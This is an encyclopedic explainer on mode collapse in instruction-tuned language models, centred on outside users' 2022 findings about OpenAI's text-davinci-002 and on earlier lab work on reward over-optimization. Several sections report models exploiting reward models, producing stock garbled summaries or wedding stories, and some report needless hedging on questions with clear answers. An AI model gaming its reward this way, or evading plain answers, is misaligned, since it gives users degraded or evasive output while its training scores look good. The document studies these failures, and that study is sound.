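# Mode collapse in instruction-tuned language models and its discovery by outside API users

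## What is mode collapse in a language model?

Mode collapse is when a generative model mostly produces a few outputs even though many others would be acceptable. In a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, users can see it by asking the same open question many times and getting nearly the same answer each time. Language models show more mode collapse after developers give them further training to act as assistants.

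Mode collapse became a subject of discussion in 2022, when people outside OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, noticed it in a model named text-davinci-002. They had no access to the model's internals or training records and used it through OpenAI's public API (application programming interface), a paid service that takes in text and returns a model's continuation of it. They blamed a training method named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but it turned out that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model.

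### Probabilities, sampling and entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary of tens of thousands comes next. A separate procedure draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it.

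Differences in a model's confidence in each token compound quickly over a whole answer. If a model assigns 99 percent probability to each token of a 20-token answer, it will produce that exact answer in about 82 percent of samples. If the probability is 50 percent per token, the same answer will appear about once in a million samples.

Researchers usually work with the log probability, the logarithm of the probability a model gives a token. It is 0 for a certainty and falls as the token becomes less likely. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 10 percent has a log probability of −2.30, and one with a probability of 99.1 percent has a log probability of −0.009. The early OpenAI API reported log probabilities for the most likely tokens at each position, so users could see both the randomly drawn token and the likely alternatives.

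Entropy measures how spread out a whole distribution is. In bits, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all the options. If a model gives each of ten possible answers to a question a probability of 10 percent, the entropy is 3.32 bits. If it gives one answer 99.1 percent and the other nine 0.1 percent each, the entropy is about 0.10 bits.

Low entropy is not a fault in itself. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) show in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a healthy model's distribution is flat in some contexts, with tens or hundreds of reasonable next words, and sharply peaked in others. For example, only one word belongs after "the capital of France is". The definition of mode collapse must therefore include the condition "where many would be acceptable", and someone has to judge when it holds.

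Temperature is a setting the user applies when sampling, and it doesn't change the model itself. If u is the raw score the model gives a token and t is the temperature, the token's probability is exp(u/t) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are. Lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and near 0 the most likely token is almost always chosen. Higher values make the probabilities more even.

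### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, most of it from the web. This training rewards the model for matching how often each continuation occurs, so if a phrase continues in ten different ways about equally often, the best prediction gives each a roughly equal probability. Repeated samples from a base model therefore tend to differ. Base models are also awkward for customers to use, because they often continue the text of a request instead of fulfilling it.

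Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to make a base model useful as an assistant. A model that has learned during post-training to follow instructions in a prompt is called an instruction-tuned model, whatever the training method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step method that OpenAI developed for its InstructGPT models.

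1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its base model GPT-3 to imitate them. The training set held about 13,000 prompts. This step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give any answer a single score, such that the gap between two scores predicts how likely a labeler is to prefer one answer to the other.
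3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusted the fine-tuned model to score higher. A KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, lowered the reward as the model's probabilities moved away from those it had after the first step. Its purpose was to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model.

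The whole sequence is called RLHF. It worked well by OpenAI's standard, which was what labelers preferred. They chose the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85 percent of the time over those of GPT-3, which has the same size and architecture.

Supervised fine-tuning alone can also produce a model that follows instructions. Ouyang and colleagues mention in a footnote that earlier InstructGPT models on the API had learned only from demonstrations. A user therefore could not infer from a model's ability to follow instructions that it had been trained with reinforcement learning.

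### Where the term comes from

The term comes from earlier work on image generation. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a method that trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator estimates whether a given image came from the training data or from the generator. The generator is trained to cause the discriminator to make mistakes. The paper also warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different random inputs into the same output.

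Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) treats that phrase as another name for mode collapse. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse, in which a generator repeats one color scheme or texture or produces several views of the same dog, is common. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains the name using the statistical meaning of "mode", a peak of a distribution. The training data have many peaks, and the generator reproduces only some of them. In a toy example that both works reprint, the data form several clusters of points on a plane. The generator produces one cluster at a time and moves to another once the discriminator has learned to reject it.

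*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus for the AI safety company Conjecture, borrowed the term from generative adversarial networks (GANs) to describe the behavior of text-davinci-002. The analogy is loose. A collapsed image generator has failed to learn the variety of its training data, partly because of the contest between the GAN's two networks, the generator and the discriminator. Ordinary language models have no discriminator, and the base model did learn the variety, but later training removed it. It therefore makes sense to compare a collapsed language model with its base model, or with the range of answers that people would accept. Collapse can also be easier to detect in a language model, because the model computes probabilities at every step and anyone who can read them may see the narrowing in a single answer. A GAN has no explicit probabilities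 for its outputs, so a researcher has to draw many samples to find a collapse.

Writers on language models use the term "mode collapse" in different ways. Conjecture's post defines it as drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, defines it in measurable terms, as a large increase in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its output distribution. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, use it to mean low output diversity, which they measure by comparing the wording, meaning and logical content of finished answers. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, extends the term to tendencies that appear across different prompts, such as a model's tendency to make unrhymed poems rhyme.

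A model can count as collapsed under one of these definitions but not another. For example, it may spread probability across synonyms at every word, which keeps its entropy high, yet produce text with the same opinion in every sample. Results on "mode collapse" can therefore be compared only when studies measure it in comparable ways.

### Low temperature, repetition and model collapse

A low temperature setting is unlikely to explain a tuned model's low entropy, although some people who heard about janus's observations proposed it, and a base model at a low temperature does look much the same. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the options, and ten equally likely answers stay equally likely at every setting, so no temperature can turn the even distribution in the example above into the lopsided one. Conjecture's post reports that when text-davinci-002 was asked for random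 numbers, it ranked them in an order that appeared unrelated to the order from davinci, the base model used for comparison.

Raising the temperature does not undo the collapse either, because it also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. In the lopsided example, a temperature of 2 lowers the favored answer from 99.1 to 78 percent, but a real vocabulary also contains tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense in the context. If the example included 50,000 of them, each with a probability of one in a billion at temperature 1, they would be harmless at that temperature. At temperature 2 they would take 55 percent of the total, and the nine neglected answers together would get 10 percent. In Conjecture's post, samples stayed close to the stock answer as the temperature rose, then broke down into nonsense at 1.9. The essay on Branwen's site claims that the distribution is the same at all temperatures.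 This is close to right as practical advice, but it is too strong, since temperature alters any distribution that is not perfectly even.

Repetition within one text is a separate fault from mode collapse, and base models have it too. Holtzman and colleagues asked the base model GPT-2 to continue a story about unicorns, using beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing at random. The model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found the same effect for whole sentences. Even one earlier repetition made another more likely in over 90 percent of cases. Random sampling reduces the problem because it is less likely to start such a loop.

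A reader can spot a loop of this kind in a single text. In mode collapse, every answer can be fluent and free of repeated sentences, but the answers are too similar to one another. The two problems can occur together. Conjecture's post notes that text-davinci-002 copied passages from its own prompt more readily than davinci did.

The similar term "model collapse" describes the degradation that occurs when models train on the output of other models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a degenerative process across generations, in which each model trains on text from the one before. Rare events disappear first, and after enough rounds the output may look little like the original data, often with much less variance. In the paper's experiments with a small language model, keeping 10 percent of the original data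 in each round left only minor damage. Mode collapse, by contrast, can result from a single round of tuning.

Writers do not always separate mode collapse from model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, one of which, the loss or blending of peaks in the real data, is sometimes called "mode collapse". The two processes can also overlap. According to a passage from the data company Scale quoted by VentureBeat (2022), OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and on highly scored samples from models, a method OpenAI named FeedME. Tuning on those samples amounts to one filtered round of training on generated text.

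### The OpenAI models involved

Six OpenAI systems recur in the discussion, with confusingly similar names.

| Model | Release | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | May 2020, as GPT-3 | Base model, about 175 billion parameters |
| text-davinci-001 | Early 2022 | Instruction-tuned model |
| code-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 | Base model for text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 | Instruction-tuned model, built on code-davinci-002 |
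| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | Instruction-tuned model, trained with RLHF |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Chat assistant for the general public |

The date for GPT-3 comes from Techzine's *OpenAI releases new GPT-3 generative text model*. OpenAI announced the two March 2022 models together, in an announcement about inserting and editing text that did not say how they were trained. The exact day comes from a forum post of the time, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*. VentureBeat dates text-davinci-003 to the Monday of the week ChatGPT appeared, and The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* reproduces a post about it by OpenAI's Jan Leike dated 28 November.

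The fourth row of the table complicates outsiders' comparisons, because a contrast between davinci and text-davinci-002 mixes the effect of tuning with that of a different base model. This makes code-davinci-002 the better baseline. OpenAI has withdrawn its index of these models, but a Chinese copy on cfanz.cn lists code-davinci-002 as a base model and text-davinci-002 as a tuned model built on it. In the forum thread OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, the company also confirmed that text-davinci-002 was trained on additional data, as recent as June 2021. Outside users can no longer repeat most of these comparisons. The OpenAI forum notice *PSA* gave 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for davinci and all three text-davinci models.

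A later model named davinci-002 is different from text-davinci-002. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes it as a replacement for the original davinci and curie base models, not trained to follow instructions. In older writing, "davinci-002" can mean the tuned model, text-davinci-002, as it does in the 2022 Scale passage in VentureBeat.

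## What did outside users of the OpenAI API see in 2022?

Outside users of the OpenAI API saw text-davinci-002 give nearly the same answer each time to prompts that davinci continued in many different ways. The fullest record is *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by janus that Conjecture published on 8 November 2022. In it, janus tried odd questions, short fiction and requests for random numbers, then ran two tests of whether the tuned model was behaving like a base model at a low temperature. In the post, janus attributed the behavior to RLHF, but withdrew that claim eleven days later.

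### Scott Alexander's earlier account

About seven weeks earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander had described some of janus's observations in *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, on Astral Codex Ten. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released an audio version on 20 September. Alexander compared an older GPT-3 model with the newest one, which he called InstructGPT, and found the newer model efficient, to the point and boring. When he gave the older model the opening of a text about whether God exists, he likened its output to an average Facebook comment on theology.

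Alexander's clearest example was a request for a random number. The older model sometimes did as asked and sometimes failed, in a different way each time. The newer one almost always gave 63, and when it didn't, it usually gave 66. If the user reworded the request, the model favored a different number. The API reported a 36 percent probability for 63, but Alexander saw it more often. Either a temperature below 1 or chance in a small number of draws could explain the gap.

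Alexander had set both models to the same temperature, so that setting could not explain the difference between them. He wrote that the newer model still seemed "colder" and attributed this to its training.

Astral Codex Ten also reported a stock response to criticism. Given the sentence "Transformer language models are bad", or a claim that they don't work, the newer model continued with a defense of language models. The cruder claim that they "suck" did not trigger the defense. Alexander thought this harmless and funny. As with the random numbers, one response is very likely for a given wording, but a different wording can change it.

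### "Are bugs real?"

The main example in Conjecture's post is the question "Are bugs real?". At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave very similar replies each time, usually starting with a statement that the question had no one definitive answer. Its replies to "Are AIs real?" followed almost the same template. In contrast, davinci's continuations of the bug question varied widely.

The interface janus used was nearly identical to the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. It colored each token in an answer by its probability, from green for the most likely to red for the least likely. A menu listed the main alternatives at any chosen position, and a column beside the answer showed other samples from the same prompt. This let janus check whether the answers agreed and how likely the model had been to answer differently. Most of the text in text-davinci-002's answers was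 green, and many tokens had a probability above 99 percent.

To compare whole phrases, janus drew charts in which the height of each block shows the probability of a sequence of tokens. In davinci's chart, the probability split quickly among many short branches, while in text-davinci-002's chart, for a similar question about bugs, a few branches kept a high probability. After a line break, text-davinci-002 was more than 50 percent likely to continue with "There is no". That phrase takes about five tokens, so the average probability at each step was roughly 87 percent or higher.

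The post makes the evasive answer seem somewhat more common than it was. Another user repeated the bare question and checked the probabilities of the first word. "Yes" had 38 percent and usually led to "Yes, bugs are real". "There" had 36 percent and usually led to a reply that there was no simple answer. The first letters of "Bugs are real" had another 12 percent. About half of all samples therefore gave a plain and correct answer. A reader who checked the figure for the evasive answer had expected it to be closer to 90 percent than 36. When the prompt asked for a clear and concise answer, more than 95 percent of replies were straightforward.

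These figures show that the model had two or three stock answers to the bare question, and that after the first word it followed one of them almost without variation. The example is therefore evidence of an odd confidence in exact phrasing, since people could word either answer in many ways. High confidence that bugs are real would not be a fault, because they are real.

At first janus suspected overfitting, meaning that the model had learned a pattern from its training examples too rigidly and applied it where it did not belong. OpenAI's examples probably included answers to controversial questions, carefully worded to avoid alienating anyone. "Are bugs real?" has the same form as "Are ghosts real?", so it might have triggered the same kind of answer. This is a reasonable explanation for the bug question, but after trying the model on fiction, janus began to doubt that overfitting was the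 whole explanation.

### The attorney who kept leaving

A story about a chatbot's lawyer changed janus's mind. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had argued publicly that LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, was sentient and had hired a lawyer through him. Janus gave text-davinci-002 the start of a "greentext" narrated by LaMDA's lawyer. Greentext is a form from the message board 4chan in which a narrator called "anon" tells a story in short lines.

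The model ended the story almost identically each time, with the lawyer leaving, although janus thought the story was clearly only beginning at that point. The lawyer still left when the story was restarted from a slightly later line. The samples varied mainly in how the Google employee felt, which was usually "disappointed" or "relieved" and in one sample "crestfallen".

Conjecture's post treats this as stranger than the bug answers. OpenAI's training data is unlikely to have contained many 4chan stories about language models with lawyers, let alone ones that stop short, so the model could not have learned this ending from similar examples. The post concludes that the collapse itself had spread to material unlike the training data. If so, a developer could not prevent it just by removing some evasive answers from the training set.

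The opening may have steered any model toward that ending, which weakens the inference. A lawyer who has just told his client's friend that machines have no rights has little reason to stay. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later re-test, found that davinci often ended the story the same way at a low temperature. Another user got decent, longer stories from text-davinci-002 at temperature 1 by asking for a long greentext.

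Fiction also led janus to a broader interpretation. A prompt for a base model leaves many facts open, such as who is speaking and what happened before, and repeated samples fill them in differently, producing stories that contradict one another. With text-davinci-002, janus often found that nearly all continuations that fit the prompt had tiny probabilities, including ones that were accurate and harmless by OpenAI's standards. To janus, this concentration on one specific outcome looked more like an agent pursuing a goal than a simulation of many possible texts. janus presented this as an impression and left its significance open.

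### Random numbers and a loaded die

Random numbers are a better test than stories because the right amount of variety is easier to state. An even distribution over the 101 integers from 0 to 100 gives each one just under 1 percent. Each of these integers is also a single token, so one query can reveal their probabilities without hundreds of samples.

The prompt was a request for a random integer between 0 and 100, followed by the start of a reply that stopped just before the number. Ian McKenzie, who worked with janus on a related project, plotted the probability that davinci and text-davinci-002 assigned to each integer. The plot for davinci was fairly flat, with a small peak at 42, while the plot for text-davinci-002 had a much taller peak at 97.

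Other prompts gave the same general result, and Conjecture's post reports several regularities.

- The likeliest number in text-davinci-002 was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability from about 10 percent to about 70 percent depending on the prompt.
- A small change in wording seldom changed that number, though it could reorder the rest. An entirely different prompt often produced a new one.
- The distribution from davinci hardly moved when the wording changed slightly.
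- Saying explicitly that the number should be random made both models' distributions more even.

The range from 10 to 70 percent covers very different degrees of collapse. An even distribution over 101 integers has an entropy of 6.66 bits. If one number has a 70 percent probability and the other hundred are equally likely, the entropy is 2.87 bits. If the top number has only a 10 percent probability, the entropy can be as high as 6.45 bits, barely below the maximum. The actual values were lower than these because the remaining numbers were not equally likely. Still, a prompt at the bottom of the range could produce a distribution that was nearly flat apart from one spike.

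A labeler would have no obvious reason to reward 97 over 96, so janus thought it unlikely that OpenAI's training had directly encouraged these preferences. This makes the number preferences more puzzling than the cautious answers about bugs, which resemble something a company might want.

One objection is that the uneven distribution could be a correct prediction of what people would write. The prompt did not say how the number was chosen, and people who name a "random" number have favorites, which a model that predicts human text well should reproduce. To address this, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker reported the roll of a fair die. The speaker's preferences don't affect the roll, so a correct prediction would be close to even.

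On the die prompts, text-davinci-002 favored the highest number. When another user later repeated the test with a six-sided die, the model gave six a probability of more than 73 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for a fair die. In the post, janus wrote that the model was simulating either a weighted die or a dishonest reporter.

The die prompts make imitation a much less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out. Writers who invent a die roll for a story may also prefer a six, and the training text of any language model includes such stories. But a probability above 73 percent would be an extreme estimate of how often they choose one.

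### Raising the temperature

If, as suggested, tuning had merely lowered the model's effective temperature, users could have reversed the change by raising the sampling temperature. For example, if tuning had only divided every raw score by 0.6, as a temperature setting of 0.6 does, sampling at 1 divided by 0.6, or about 1.67, would have recovered the original distribution exactly. For any such rescaling, some setting above 1 must bring back answers that are both varied and sensible.

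Before the test, janus expected it to fail because the tuned model seemed to have lost or gained complicated information, and scaling every score by the same number could not undo that. When janus asked text-davinci-002 the bug question again at higher temperatures, the answers changed little at 1.4 and broke down into nonsense at 1.9.

The beginnings of the samples at temperature 1.9 are the most informative part of this test, because once a model draws one nonsensical token, it has to continue from nonsense, and the rest of the answer usually goes wrong too. Before that point, the samples still followed the stock answer closely. As the temperature rose, the model went from too little variety to gibberish without producing varied, sensible answers in between.

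A simple rescaling has trouble explaining both the stock beginnings and the gibberish. If tuning had divided the scores by 0.6, sampling at temperature 1.9 would be equivalent to running the original model at 1.14, and the beginnings should have been more varied than usual. Dividing the scores by 0.3 would make it equivalent to 0.57, which would explain the stock beginnings, but a model at 0.57 does not produce gibberish. The test therefore counts against a uniform drop in temperature, but the post covers only one question, and another prompt might behave differently.

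In the post, janus also considered whether some other adjustment could recover the lost variety. Janus found that most of the likeliest alternatives to the top choice were still reasonable words, although their probabilities had shrunk almost to zero. The model had therefore kept much of its information about which continuations make sense.

One possible fix is to remove any token with an extremely high probability, or reduce its probability, and share the difference among the other tokens. According to Conjecture, this might work in particular cases but would fail as a general fix. Sometimes a very high probability is correct, for example when the model has written the first half of a word and only one second half fits. Reducing the probability there would produce misspelled or incoherent text. To apply the method correctly, one would have to understand the text well enough to know, at each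 position, whether several continuations should be possible.

### Editing an answer partway through

The other test concerned what janus called attractors. The term comes from dynamical systems, where an attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. For a language model, it is an ending or template that the text returns to after someone alters it.

This test used temperature 0, where identical prompts are expected to produce identical answers. But even a deterministic model may continue differently after the text is edited. If it still returns to the same conclusion, something other than the lack of random sampling must be the cause.

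An answer to a variation of the bug question opened with the claim that there was no one answer and concluded that "it is up to the individual to decide" whether to believe in bugs. In the opening sentence, janus replaced "there" with "bugs", deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The new text fit the change and then reached the same conclusion in slightly different words.

Next, janus made a larger edit. Where the answer explained why some people might think that bugs are real, janus added that they do so because they naively mistake shadows for substance. The model continued from this peculiar reason, but its final sentence matched the original answer's word for word.

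After several more edits, one answer concluded that bugs are probably real instead of leaving the matter to the individual. Its tokens were still green, so the model was assigning them the same high probability as before. janus found that edited answers generally departed from the template only for as long as the edit required and then returned to it. Different prompts led to different endings, whereas in an earlier OpenAI experiment every story had turned into a wedding party.

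This is good evidence that the model's preference for certain endings was robust, which a list of near-identical samples could not have shown. It is weaker evidence that tuning caused the preference. The edits kept an opening that denies the question has one answer, and an essay that starts that way is likely to end by leaving the matter to the reader, whoever writes it. The best control would be to give the base model the same edited openings. Conjecture's post instead relies on janus's general experience with davinci, in which janus had found no corresponding attractors even at low temperatures.

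### Prompts that did not collapse

Mode collapse in text-davinci-002 depended heavily on the prompt. It was most common with questions, instructions and other formats that probably resembled OpenAI's training examples, and was also common where the model could copy earlier text. In one case at temperature 1, the model repeated a summary from its prompt almost verbatim in both samples shown. Neither pattern explains the attorney story, which did not resemble a likely training example or copy its opening. With some other prompts, the model's answers differed in meaningful ways, although the tokens it chose still had higher probabilities on average than davinci's.

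In the best-documented exception, janus asked text-davinci-002 for a random number using a prompt that imitated a Python interpreter session. The model produced a relatively flat distribution, flatter than davinci's but less flat than code-davinci-002's. The method worked much less well when janus placed the same kind of code inside a chat.

The Python result shows that the tuned model could still spread probability over many numbers in some contexts. It also suggests that the format of a conversation with an assistant helped trigger the collapse, though one successful prompt and one less successful variant are weak evidence.

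A few-shot prompt, which gives the model several worked examples before the real task, could also avoid the collapse. If the examples are very different from each other, the most likely continuation is another item unlike the rest. This worked for janus in a case that began as someone else's experiment.

### Riley Goodside and the shapes of letters

Riley Goodside, another GPT-3 user, had posted on Twitter his attempts to make the model describe what the letters of the alphabet look like. The descriptions were so bad that he concluded the model had no knowledge of how letters look. Goodside at first identified the model only as GPT-3, but janus guessed that it was text-davinci-002 because the answers kept rearranging the same few parts, such as rectangles and straight or curved lines.

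This raised the possibility that a stock way of describing letters was displacing what the model had learned about each one, much as a stock reply had displaced the plain answer about bugs. To test this, janus wrote a few-shot prompt in which every example described a letter by a different method and mentioned only the parts that letter has. With this prompt, text-davinci-002 described other letters fairly accurately.

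If janus's reading is right, mode collapse can make a model look less capable than it is. Twenty wrong answers that come from the same template are little more evidence than one, but a user who sees them will naturally take them as strong evidence that the model cannot do the task. Anyone who tests a tuned model with a single style of prompt risks making this mistake.

The improvement may have another explanation, however, because worked examples usually help a language model, collapsed or not, by showing what kind of answer the user wants. The prompt supplied both varied examples and good methods for describing letters, so either could have caused the improvement. A comparison with the base model would have helped, but it was difficult to make. When one reader tried the question on davinci, it produced more questions, as if continuing a questionnaire.

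### Samples and baselines

Conjecture presented the post as a collection of observations, and janus had moved the planned sections on hypotheses and proposed experiments to a separate draft. The post used prompts that janus or others had found striking, so its examples show that severe collapse could happen, but not how often it happened in ordinary use. Estimating that would have required choosing a set of prompts in advance and reporting the results for all of them.

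The samples were small and the post contains no significance tests, which matters most for the stories. If a user draws ten completions and all ten end the same way, the true rate of that ending could still be as low as 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The random-number results do not have this problem, because the API reported the probabilities directly. They are uncertain because they depend on the choice of prompt, and both the most likely number and its probability changed from one prompt to another.

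A reader's later review, reproduced with Conjecture's post, called the post a case study whose exact details were not very important. The reviewer thought its main contribution was popularizing the phrase "mode collapse" for language models. The reviewer also valued the post as a rare example of research whose questions came from watching what a model does over long stretches of text, since most published work began with questions chosen beforehand.

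Another difficulty, which a footnote in the post acknowledges, is that the baseline was davinci instead of code-davinci-002. For random numbers, janus compared the two and found that code-davinci-002's distributions were typically very similar to davinci's, and that its ranking of the numbers was apparently just as unrelated to text-davinci-002's. The post describes no equivalent check for the bug question, the attorney story or the edited answers.

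## What did the laboratories already know?

By 2020, AI laboratories knew that training a language model to earn a high reward could reduce its output to a few stock texts, and they used a penalty to prevent this. By mid-2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that, in some tests, their models assigned higher probabilities to their outputs after tuning. Most of these findings came from experimental models or tests with a fixed set of answers, whereas janus described a model that OpenAI was selling to the public.

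### The penalty against collapse

Reward training encourages collapse because it raises the model's average score. If a reward model scores one answer 8 and every other answer lower, the language model gets the highest average by giving that answer every time. If several answers tie for the top score, the average is the same however the model divides its probability among them, so the reward does not favor keeping more than one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) concluded that simply maximizing a reward unavoidably leads to collapse.

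The usual protection is the KL penalty, which OpenAI used partly to keep a model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give it a second purpose, which is to deter the model from "collapsing to a single mode". In their experiments at OpenAI, the full reward for a summary y of a post x was:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

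Here r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the summary's probability before reinforcement learning, π is its probability now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training raises a summary's probability from one in a thousand to almost 1. The natural logarithm of π/π₀ is then about 6.9, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.69 points each time the model produces that summary. The change improves the model's average score after the penalty only if the summary scores at least 0.69 points more than the model's earlier summaries did on average.

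OpenAI had also trained a model without the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) includes samples from this model, which was trained to write positive text using an automatic sentiment score instead of human judges. The model continued a romantic passage with "easily easily easily!", and such output scored about 8 points on average. When the researchers added a bonus for high entropy, the model wrote longer strings of unrelated word fragments and scored about the same. Rewarding entropy alone therefore doesn't solve the problem, because gibberish can also have high entropy.

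### The summarizer with one template

In 2020 OpenAI also over-optimized models on purpose. Stiennon and colleagues were training models to summarize Reddit posts, and they wanted to know how far they could optimize against the reward model before its scores became useless. They trained a range of models against an early version of it, using different penalty strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

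An appendix shows what one heavily optimized model wrote. Its summaries were angry complaints built on the same template, whether the post was about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent or a wish to learn gymnastics. Typically someone "stubbornly postponees" something, "negatively effecting" some part of the writer's life, and the summary ends with the invented word "thoghtwise" and a rude plea for change. In the first eight examples, "negatively effecting" appears every time and "postponees" four times.

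This model had moved very far from its starting point, with a KL divergence of about 250. For a summary of 48 tokens, the maximum length, that is about 5.2 per token in natural logarithms, so training had made a typical token in these summaries roughly 180 times as likely as before.

Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still reflected the rough gist of each post. The model could therefore still respond to its input, but its answers to different posts had become similar in form. The appendix gives only one summary per post, so it doesn't show how much repeated summaries of the same post would have differed. Conjecture's post cites these samples as an earlier example of mode collapse, so janus did not claim to be the first to see it.

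### The wedding parties

The same post made another OpenAI case public. Paul Christiano, who had led the summarization team, told janus that while he was at OpenAI, researchers accidentally over-optimized a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model's text ended up describing a wedding party whatever prompt they gave it. The story usually moved to the wedding by plausible steps, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

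The section break reminded janus of power-seeking, because a break frees the rest of the text from what came before and allows more endings. Christiano had a simpler explanation for the weddings. The sentiment model was a weak predictor and probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding scored highest as a continuation of any story.

Christiano's explanation also covers a difference janus had noticed: text-davinci-002 had different stock endings for different prompts. If its training rewarded answers that suited the request, different requests would have different best answers. In the post, janus speculated instead that a model first acquires many attractors, which merge as optimization continues. Christiano's explanation doesn't require merging, only that the two rewards give high scores to different outputs.

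The wedding story is thin evidence because it has no published samples, counts or training details, and janus introduced it as "something like this". The researchers tried only prompts from a fiction dataset, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further.

### Collapse with the penalty in place

A KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety, particularly when it is weak. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman trained the base model GPT-2 to write text that a classifier would rate "very positive". They compared their own method with several others, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Two sentences made up about 80 percent of the penalized model's 10,000 samples: one thanking readers for supporting community journalism, which appeared 4,418 times, and one advertising news coverage, which appeared 3,560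 times.

Another comparison model produced the journalism sentence all 10,000 times. Its reward combined the classifier's verdict on a sentence with the probability that the original GPT-2 gave it. Khalifa and colleagues explain that many sentences can satisfy a classifier, but typically only one of them has the highest probability under the original model. The printed examples from a third model, trained on the classifier's verdict alone, included no exact duplicates but consisted largely of words such as "quality" and "performance" repeated in different orders, a kind of collapse that a count of identical outputs would miss.

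These results are for rival methods in a paper that proposes a new one, and the sentence counts come from only one of 17 tasks. Averaged over all 17, the penalized method produced less varied text than the proposed method, and its training was less stable. The proposed method trains toward a whole target distribution instead of the highest reward. It kept more variety, but some of its samples failed to meet the requirement.

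At DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained a model to write questions that would expose faults in a chatbot. They added a KL penalty to keep the model from settling on a single high-reward question, and tested different weights for it. At a weight of 0.4, the questions were about as varied as a set written by people. At 0.3, the lowest weight they tried, 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what someone would do if they were invisible. The researchers knew that weakening the penalty would reduce variety and accepted this in exchange for higher reward.

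In the same study, supervised fine-tuning also reduced variety. The researchers trained the question writer on its own successful questions, making only one pass through the data to preserve diversity. Its questions were still less varied than those from an untuned model given a few successful questions in its prompt. FeedME likewise trained a model on selected samples of model output. The DeepMind paper appeared in February 2022, a month before text-davinci-002, so there was already published evidence that narrowing does not require reinforcement learning. That evidence was easy to overlook, since questions chosen for one purpose are bound to be somewhat alike.

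### Certainty in ordinary tuned models

The InstructGPT paper contains two observations close to what outside users later reported. In one, Ouyang and colleagues tested for social bias by measuring how a model divides probability between two sentences that differ in, for example, a person's gender. A model with no preference has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3 by default, but its entropy fell when the prompt told it to be respectful. The researchers found no clear pattern in the bias and wrote that the instructed models seemed more certain of their outputs, whether or not those outputs were stereotypical. This fits janus's later finding that instructions were among the prompts most likely to cause collapse.

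Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged, replying that a simple question had no one answer even when one answer was fairly clear. Asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Its reply to a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating began by denying that there is a clear answer and ended by leaving the matter to each individual, much like text-davinci-002's replies about bugs.

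Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model may have learned to favor hedging in general. This resembles janus's first guess about the bug question. But they treated hedging as a mistake in individual answers, and their paper shows one answer per prompt, so readers could not tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

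Anthropic came closer to describing the general effect. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which its researchers posted in July 2022, studies calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70 percent probability, about 70 percent of them are correct. In a quick experiment, the researchers found that an RLHF model was very poorly calibrated. This didn't surprise them, because reinforcement learning "tends to collapse" a model's predictions toward the behavior that earns the most reward.

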